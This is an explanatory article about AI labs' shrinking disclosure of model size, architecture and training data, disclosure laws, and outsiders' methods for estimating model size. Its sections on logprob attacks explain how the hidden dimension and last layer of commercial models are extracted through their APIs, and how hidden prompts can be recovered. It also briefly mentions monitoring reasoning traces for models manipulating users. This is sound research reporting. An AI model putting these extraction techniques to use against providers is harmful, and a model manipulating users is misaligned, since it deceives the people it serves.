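*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and a hidden dimension of 12,288. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

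Readers could check the GPT-3 paper's figures against each other. A model of this type has roughly 12 × layers × (hidden dimension)² parameters, which gives 174 billion for GPT-3. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens imply 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The paper's figure is 3.14 × 10^23. But OpenAI did not identify the books in the training data and never released the weights.

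Three years later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* disclosed only that GPT-4 was a transformer (the design behind nearly all large language models), trained on public and licensed data and fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The report includes a chart of how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, but the chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much was used.

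Google became less open about its models at about the same time. Its *PaLM* paper of April 2022 gave the model's parameter count (540 billion), number of layers (118) and hidden dimension (18,432), but its *PaLM 2 Technical Report* of May 2023 withheld the size and architecture of the largest models. Anthropic described research models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2022 but has never published the size of a Claude model.

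### What the latest cards contain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a *system card* with each major model, and Google publishes a *model card*, which is usually shorter. These are the closest thing to the old technical papers, but they mainly cover safety tests and performance.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Google, Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
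| Parameters | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Architecture | Nothing | Nothing | Sparse mixture-of-experts transformer |
| Tokenizer | Nothing | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| Training compute | No figure | Apparently no figure | Type of chip (Google's own TPUs), no amount |
| Training data | "Diverse datasets", with filtering to reduce personal information | A "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data | Web documents, code, images, audio and video |
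| Post-training | Reinforcement learning, to make the model reason before it answers | Fine-tuning for alignment, no methods | Instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preferences |

The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs, one of them about how to read comparisons with older models. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data, but the training section does not describe those changes. By contrast, OpenAI gives a figure to two decimal places (99.79%) for Astra's resistance to one kind of prompt injection.

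OpenAI disclosed slightly more in its launch publicity. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Readers can't calculate the total training compute from that figure without knowing how long the training run lasted.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic does say that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ in their safeguards. Disclosure probably changed little with the next versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, covers training under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

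Google discloses the most of the three. It says that Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the *active* parameters are a fraction of the total. Readers can infer that the model may cost much less to run than its total size suggests, but not how much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more essential information than Google's earlier cards contained.

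Readers may have to consult several of Google DeepMind's model cards to find information about a later Gemini model. For architecture, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers them to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the model's limitations.

Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, also lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google updated on 13 October 2026. Whether the card gives more detail about the architecture is unconfirmed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section called "Model Training", but it is about a page long and falls under safety and security mitigations, so it probably covers safety training.

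### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023, measures disclosure more systematically. The researchers define 100 yes-or-no indicators and award one point for each that a company satisfies. The December 2025 edition has 34 indicators on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and 36 on its distribution and use. It covers 13 companies. Seven wrote their own reports on what they disclose, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

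The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the 2025 average as 40 in its abstract, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), rounds it to 41. Among the leading closed developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a large company can satisfy nearly all of the indicators.

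The fall of 17 points overstates how much companies cut back. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also scored a different group of companies, including four newcomers (xAI, Midjourney and two Chinese companies) that averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to 49, and the new indicators may account for some of that.

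Individual cases that don't depend on the scoring also show labs disclosing less information or disclosing it later. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 operations) but not in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

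Four of the indicators cover model information:

- **Basic properties:** the types of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture
- **Deeper properties:** a detailed description of the architecture
- **Dependencies:** any models from which the developer derived this one, such as a teacher model for distillation
- **Inference:** the computing and time the model needs for a specified task on specified hardware

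Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI satisfied none of the four indicators. A company earns the first point only if it discloses every basic property, so one that scored zero may still have disclosed some. Google, for example, had said that Gemini 2.5 was a sparse mixture-of-experts model, but had not given its size. Anthropic is not among the six, so it must have satisfied at least one indicator, though not the first, since it doesn't publish Claude's size.

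The scores describe older models. Stanford CRFM (2025) assessed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5, Anthropic's Claude 4 and xAI's Grok 3. There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition, but the earlier editions came out seven and then nineteen months apart, so the gap does not mean the project has ended.

### How outsiders estimate a model's size

Without official figures, outsiders rely on leaks, executives' remarks, prices, speeds and tests of what a model knows. Logprobs can reveal the hidden dimension much more precisely, but only where a provider returns them.

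The most widely repeated leak concerns GPT-4. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion parameters, used about 280 billion of them for each token, and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token, applied to the 280 billion parameters, gives 2.2 × 10^25 operations, close to the firm's own figure of 2.15 × 10^25. The match is only weak evidence that the leak is accurate, since anyone who knows the rule could make up numbers that fit. In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, showed a slide that mentioned a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and may have known the true size, or it may have taken the number from the leak.

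Executives sometimes state a model's size. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. As head of xAI, Musk was in a position to know, but the company published nothing that would let others check.

Researchers can estimate a model's size from its speed because the hardware must read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used speeds and prices to estimate that GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil warned that the figures could be off by a factor of two.

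A simplified version of the calculation for GPT-4o shows where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose OpenAI ran the model on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each can read 3.35 terabytes of memory a second, for a total of 26.8 terabytes. If a customer receives 100 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 268 gigabytes per token. At one byte per parameter, that allows 268 billion parameters. Real systems run below the maximum speed, and at half that speed the estimate drops to 134 billion.

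Each assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of two:

| Change to the assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 134 billion |
| Two bytes per parameter instead of one | 67 billion |
| Sixteen chips instead of eight | 268 billion |
| Sixteen chips, and two tokens from each reading of the weights | 536 billion |

The last row accounts for the common technique of having a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them together. The highest estimate is eight times the lowest, and Erdil's 200 billion is well within that range. Mixture-of-experts models are harder still to estimate, because the hardware reads only the active parameters to produce a token for a single customer but reads most of the model when it serves many customers at once. The result can therefore fall anywhere between the active and total parameter counts.

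A model's price and speed can be only loosely linked to its size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5, and reported speeds up to 30% higher than Fable 5.1's. Neither change shows that the model shrank, because a provider can change both speed and price a great deal through the way it runs a model, or change the price alone by accepting a smaller profit. Anthropic, for example, sells a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price.

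Tests of factual knowledge avoid the problem of hardware. A model has to store an obscure fact, such as a little-known person's date of birth, in its weights because it can't work it out. Testers ask open-weight models of known size many obscure questions, fit a curve that relates scores to size, and use it to estimate the closed model's size from its score. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports controlled experiments in which models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in training, but only about one bit after seeing it 100 times. The size estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of two because one developer repeated its data more often than another. The test also fails if the model looks up the answers online or declines to guess.

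OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra give only a very loose upper limit on its active parameters. If each of 100,000 GPUs performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible round number for recent chips, together they would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in a month and 10^27 in four months. OpenAI also disclosed that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute by six operations per parameter for each of 10 trillion tokens gives at most 4 trillion active parameters for one month of training, or 17 trillion for four. The real number could be far lower, because the model may have processed many more tokens and OpenAI must have spent part of the compute on reinforcement learning. These figures are consistent with a model of 300 billion active parameters or one of 3 trillion.

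### What the law requires

The EU law goes furthest on architecture, but it directs that information to regulators and to companies that build on the model.

| Law | What developers must publish | Does the public learn the architecture? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | No | In force since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
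| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act sets different rules for three audiences. For regulators, a developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's architecture, number of parameters, main design choices, training methods, data origin, compute, training time and energy use. Regulators can therefore obtain nearly everything OpenAI published about GPT-3, plus details it did not publish, but they must keep trade secrets confidential.

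Companies that build the model into their own products get less information. Annex XII entitles them to the architecture, the parameter count and what they need to use the model properly, subject to the developer's trade secrets. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides a standard form for meeting these duties. Developers need only describe the architecture in general terms on the form, and they can give these customers a size range instead of an exact parameter count. The highest range is "more than 1 trillion", which may well cover several current flagship models. The code only encourages developers to consider making the documentation public.

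Developers must give the public a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using an AI Office template that has no field for the architecture or parameter count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as an aid to copyright holders and others with legitimate interests. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

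OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides details beyond those in a system card. OpenAI states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, and that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data. OpenAI also trained the model on conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings. The training material includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. These figures are the template's top ranges, which have no upper limit.

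Other answers are vague. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl. When asked whether it had bought licences from rights holders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no and described "broad partnerships". It says its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so some of the material must come from someone else's archive.

The largest gap concerns websites. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the template requires developers to publish a list of the sites that supplied the most data, which for large companies means the top 10% of domains by volume. OpenAI gave only categories in the field for the most relevant domain names, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". This does not appear to meet the requirement, and a newspaper could not tell from it whether OpenAI had used its site.

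The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running survey from Trinity College Dublin, has found 80 public summaries of training content and graded 64 of them. It grades transparency and usefulness separately, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google scored above C+ on either measure. Several small European developers got an A or A+ on both, so the template does allow for a useful summary.

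The lab also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it could find none. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI account for 24 of them, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The list is preliminary and may overstate the number of violations. For example, a model without its own summary may be covered by an earlier one, as OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases of that model.

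Enforcement seems to have encouraged publication. Earlier in 2026, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is now investigating compliance. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but won't examine whether a particular work was in the training data. Rights holders have to prove that in court.

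#### California

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offer to Californians. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed any data, and whether it used synthetic data. None of the items concerns architecture, parameter count or training compute. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

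xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 in December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that forcing it to publish the information amounted to taking its property without compensation, and that the law violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That ruling left the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional. If xAI does eventually win on trade secrets, a future law that required companies to publish their architecture would probably face the same objection.

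SB 53 covers developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 320 times GPT-3's compute. Before or when a developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and types of output. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, say how much outside evaluators were involved, and publish a framework for managing such risks. They may remove trade secrets from these documents but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

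A report under SB 53 implies that the model's training used more than 10^26 operations. This gives a rough lower limit on compute, but the law does not require the developer to disclose the actual figure.

#### New York

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, but the act does not require them to disclose a model's architecture, size or training data. They will also have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

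## How can token probabilities reveal a model's design?

Logprobs can reveal a model's hidden dimension, d, because the model's last layer leaves a simple mathematical pattern in them. In March 2024 two research groups published measurements of d for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, each made through the public API for less than $1,000. By then OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs to make such measurements much more expensive.

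### How the last layer limits the logits

At each position in a text, a model computes a list of d numbers, the hidden vector. Its last layer turns them into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The layer is a matrix, W, with one row of d weights per token. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching weight in the token's row and adds up the results:

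logits = W × hidden vector

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a d of 4,096 produces 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently.

For example, suppose a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and d = 2 computes the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3) for three prompts.

| Token | Weights in W | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
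|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | −1, 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Each prompt gives five logits, but those for prompt 3 are the sums of those for prompts 1 and 2. Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two lists, because every pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). All the logit lists therefore lie on one plane in five-dimensional space. An outsider who never sees W or the hidden vectors can still collect lists until each new one is a weighted sum of those already collected. The number of independent lists is the *rank* of the stack, which here is 2, the same as d.

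APIs return logprobs instead of logits. A logprob is the logit minus a constant, which is the same for every token in a list but differs from prompt to prompt (3.94, 5.42 and 7.19 in the example). Token A's logprobs are therefore −2.94, −2.42 and −3.19, and the third is no longer the sum of the other two. For every token, the third logprob is 2.17 higher than that sum, and this shared error raises the rank to 3. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant and returns the rank to 2. Token A's values become −0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, whether one starts from logits or logprobs.

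With real models, rounding errors keep any list from being an exact mix of the others. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the independent directions in a stack of lists and measures how far the stack extends along each. These lengths drop sharply after about d directions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and came within one of the true d for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

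### The two measurements

No commercial API returned logprobs for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's returned the top five, but it also had a *logit bias* setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Researchers could reconstruct the full set of logprobs by combining the two over many requests.

Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, got OpenAI's permission to test five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden dimension they found was correct for all five.

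| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of the full last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted all of W from ada and babbage for less than $20 in total. They did not attempt this on the other three models, and at OpenAI's request they did not publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models.

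Even the full last layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 8,192 × 128,256 weights, about 1.5% of the total. Carlini and colleagues did not obtain any other layer, the number of layers or the parameter count, and they saw no immediate practical use for the layer they extracted. They recovered W only up to a change of coordinates. In the toy model, swapping the two columns of W and the two numbers in every hidden vector leaves all the logits unchanged, so no one could tell from the outputs which version the model uses.

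Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated d for a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without OpenAI's confirmation. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from the model. The sharp drop came between 4,600 and 4,650, but they put the true d at 4,096. They reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the measured rank. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference.

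The estimate of 4,096 is therefore partly a guess. Many models don't use powers of two, including babbage-002 (1,536) and the largest GPT-3 model (12,288). A size of 4,608, a multiple of 512, is also within the measured range and would fit without assuming that any lists were corrupted. The upper limit of about 4,650 is firmer. Finlayson and colleagues obtained only the space in which the model's outputs lie, not the number of layers or the weights.

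### From hidden dimension to model size

Parameter count depends on the number of layers as well as on d. In the classic design, each layer has an attention part with four d × d weight matrices and a feed-forward part with two d × 4d matrices. Each layer therefore has 4d² + 8d² = 12d² weights, and the whole model has 12 × layers × d². This is the formula that matched GPT-3's published size. A model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion parameters.

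*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed formula for newer designs. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula gives 13d² weights per layer, plus the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. For the same d and number of layers, the total is 8 billion weights.

The number of layers affects the estimate more than these refinements do. At d = 4,096, the simple rule gives 4.8 billion parameters for 24 layers and 9.7 billion for 48. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a d of 4,096 are around that size. If d were 4,608 and the model had 32 layers, the rule would give 8.2 billion.

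The rule doesn't hold for mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single feed-forward part of each layer with many alternatives, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Every expert takes in and returns vectors of length d, so adding experts increases the parameter count without changing d. The table shows how adding experts could affect a model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096, if every expert were as large as an ordinary feed-forward part.

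| Design | Weights per layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) | 12d² | 6.4 billion | 6.4 billion |
| 64 experts, 2 used per token | 516d² | 277 billion | 10.7 billion |

An outsider who measured the hidden dimension d would get 4,096 in both cases. So even someone who knew the exact hidden dimension of a mixture-of-experts model such as Gemini 3 Pro could infer little about its total size.

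### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023 and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they report that Google changed its API at the end of that period and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted using logprobs and logit bias together. Anthropic did not need to change its API because it had never offered logit bias.

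In OpenAI's API, logit bias stopped affecting the logprobs, though it still affected the text. A developer reported this in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, after raising the scores of certain tokens so that only those would appear in the list of top logprobs. This technique is useful for classification, where a program needs the probability of every label, including unlikely ones. After the change, the list showed the tokens that were most likely without the bias. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a similar thread about a multiple-choice task, the list included "The" and "Option", the likely first words of a longer answer.

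Customers did get more logprobs in return. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed at about the same time that the API could now return 20 instead of five, although Hsiao found that the limit is back to five on some newer models.

OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from echoing their input back with logprobs. According to Carlini and colleagues, this feature would have made their measurement cheaper. Researchers had also used it to score supplied text, so they lost a much more widely useful tool than the ability to bias logprobs.

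The 2024 changes made measuring d more expensive but not impossible. Finlayson and colleagues argued that two defences would work. A provider could train a new model whose design does not confine the logits in this way, which would be the most expensive option, or it could remove logit bias altogether. Removing it would hurt customers who use it to ban words or restrict answers to a fixed set. A company moving its products from OpenAI to Gemini asked Google for the setting for these purposes in *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum. OpenAI still offers it on some chat models, so Ellis and colleagues overstate the change when they write that most commercial providers have withdrawn it.

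Other defences would alter the model's outputs instead of the settings. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768 by adding extra weights and random numbers to its last layer. The additions were small enough to have little effect on its predictions.

Adding random noise to the logits works less well, because an outsider can repeat a request and average the noise away. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by generating the noise from a secret key and the model's hidden vector, so that a repeated prompt gets the same noise. They report that their best version blocks every rank measurement they tried while preserving the quality of the text. But it works by changing the model's probabilities, which is a drawback for anyone who uses logprobs to measure confidence.

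### The case for leaving the pattern visible

Finlayson and colleagues described the leak as a feature that providers might choose to keep. Each model's outputs lie in their own d-dimensional space, and even a little more training shifts that space. They found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer who knows a model's space could therefore tell when the provider has changed the model, and roughly how.

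| What the customer finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same space | No change |
| Different logits, same space | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the last layer alone |
| A space that has shifted in only a few directions | Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights |
| A different space | Fine-tuning of the whole model |

They had no efficient way to detect the third case. Customers worry about model changes and have other, less precise tests for them. Mapping the space is expensive, but only one person has to do it and share the result. After that, Finlayson and colleagues estimated, getting a full list of probabilities from a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would take about 800 requests instead of at least 20,000.

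They also argued that providers lose little, since knowing d does not let a competitor copy the model or improve its own. Carlini and colleagues were more worried that someone might extend the method to deeper layers, although they saw no obvious way to do it. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, gives a reason to think no one will. Below the last layer, very different weights can produce identical outputs. In Khilar's toy model, 87.5% of the weights in one inner matrix could change without affecting a single logit, so no amount of data would reveal them.

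The argument about harm is weaker for full lists of probabilities, because they also make distillation more effective and can reveal hidden prompts. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same low-rank pattern to work out those prompts from a model's logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues replied that both threats already existed and that their method only made them cheaper to carry out. But that can matter a great deal to a provider that relies on attacks being expensive.

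### Later work

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), the same team turned the idea into a way to prove which model produced an output. Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. If the toy model did this, its hidden vectors would all lie on a circle. W would stretch the circle into an ellipse on the plane, and all the model's logits would lie on that ellipse. In tests on four open-weight models, the team used the ellipse to identify the source of an output from the probabilities for a single token.

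An outsider can fake the flat space after mapping it, but the ellipse is much harder to reconstruct. The team estimated that collecting enough data would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. The calculation for the larger model would take thousands of years with current methods, though this is a rough extrapolation from tiny models. The team suggests that a trusted third party could hold the ellipse and settle disputes over whether a company's model produced a harmful answer. The check requires logprobs, which most flagship models no longer return. The proposals for students to debate in the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026) included a legal duty to provide logprobs.

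Logprobs can also reveal how a provider runs its model. Each number format can represent only certain values, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, searched for the constant that would turn 20 logprobs back into such values. The results indicate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format, which takes half the memory.

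Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the constant without any logprobs. When software adds a bias to a logit, it rounds the result in a way that depends on the size of the original logit, and this rounding can change which token the model picks. The method worked on all 128 test inputs with a small open-weight model, using three common programs for running models. It assumes that identical requests produce identical logits, which commercial services don't guarantee. A provider can block the leak by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias.

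*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar low-rank pattern in the logits for whole continuations of a text, beyond single tokens. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops a theory of how one could learn a model from this pattern. The pattern could eventually matter more to providers than the last layer does, because it concerns how the whole model behaves.

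Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider could still measure with only the logprob of each generated token and no logit bias. They estimated d from the logprobs, and the number of layers from how long the model took to process long prompts. On 32 open-weight models, their estimates of d were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the error in the parameter count was about 53% if they knew d, and 65% in a test that used their estimates of d. That accuracy is no better than guessing a model's size from its speed and price.

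It also costs far more, because it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method to estimate d within 30%. A typical measurement took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million. It still requires one logprob per token, so it would not work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

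## Why do the labs withhold these things?

The labs have explained why they withhold some of these things. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it kept GPT-4's design secret, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they hide their models' reasoning to stop rivals from training on it. But neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have explained why its newest models don't return logprobs, so the reasons for that change can only be inferred.

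| What the labs withhold | What a lab has said | What outsiders infer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Competition and safety (OpenAI, 2023) | Hiding running costs and profit margins |
| Training data | Trade secrets (OpenAI in 2023, xAI in court) | Fear of copyright claims |
| Reasoning traces | Monitoring, user experience and competition (OpenAI, 2024); distillation and misuse (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026) | Avoiding scrutiny |
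| Raw completion | Better results from chat, less prompt injection, freeing computing capacity (OpenAI, 2023) | Keeping safety training effective |
| Logprobs on the newest models | Apparently nothing | Distillation, leaks about hidden reasoning, support costs |

### Competition and trade secrets

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave two reasons for withholding details, competition and safety, but didn't rank them. In a March 2023 interview with the news site The Verge, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, put competition first, because GPT-4 had taken most of the company a long time to build and many others wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more in future.

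Published details help imitators. In 2022 Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3, whose size it knew from OpenAI's paper. Meta still had to collect its own data and pay for its own training, so the parameter count alone saved it little. Details of data selection and training methods are probably worth much more to a rival, since working them out takes many expensive experiments. A parameter count would mainly help outsiders estimate what a model costs to run, and therefore the provider's profit.

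Sutskever described training data as a kind of technology, and OpenAI kept it secret for the same reason as the parameter count. But he did not answer when The Verge asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data. Disclosure can be costly for a company that has used such material. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive for secrecy about data, though it doesn't explain secrecy about architecture.

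### Hidden reasoning traces

The labs have explained why they hide reasoning traces in more detail than any other restriction. When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it said it wanted to be able to monitor the traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This required the model to write freely, so OpenAI could not train the traces to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered traces. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages, and offered users a summary written by a model.

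Google and Anthropic were more open at first. In February 2025, Anthropic let customers see Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, and Google did the same with early versions of Gemini 2.5. Both companies switched to showing summaries that May. When Anthropic launched Claude 4, it said a smaller model would condense long reasoning traces, which it expected to be necessary only about 5% of the time. It said customers who wanted the raw text could contact its sales team.

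By 2026 the labs put much more weight on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that a trace can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls traces a "prime target" in its briefing *Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

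### The distillation campaigns

Labs routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. They object when a competitor distills their models without permission, often through fraudulent accounts.

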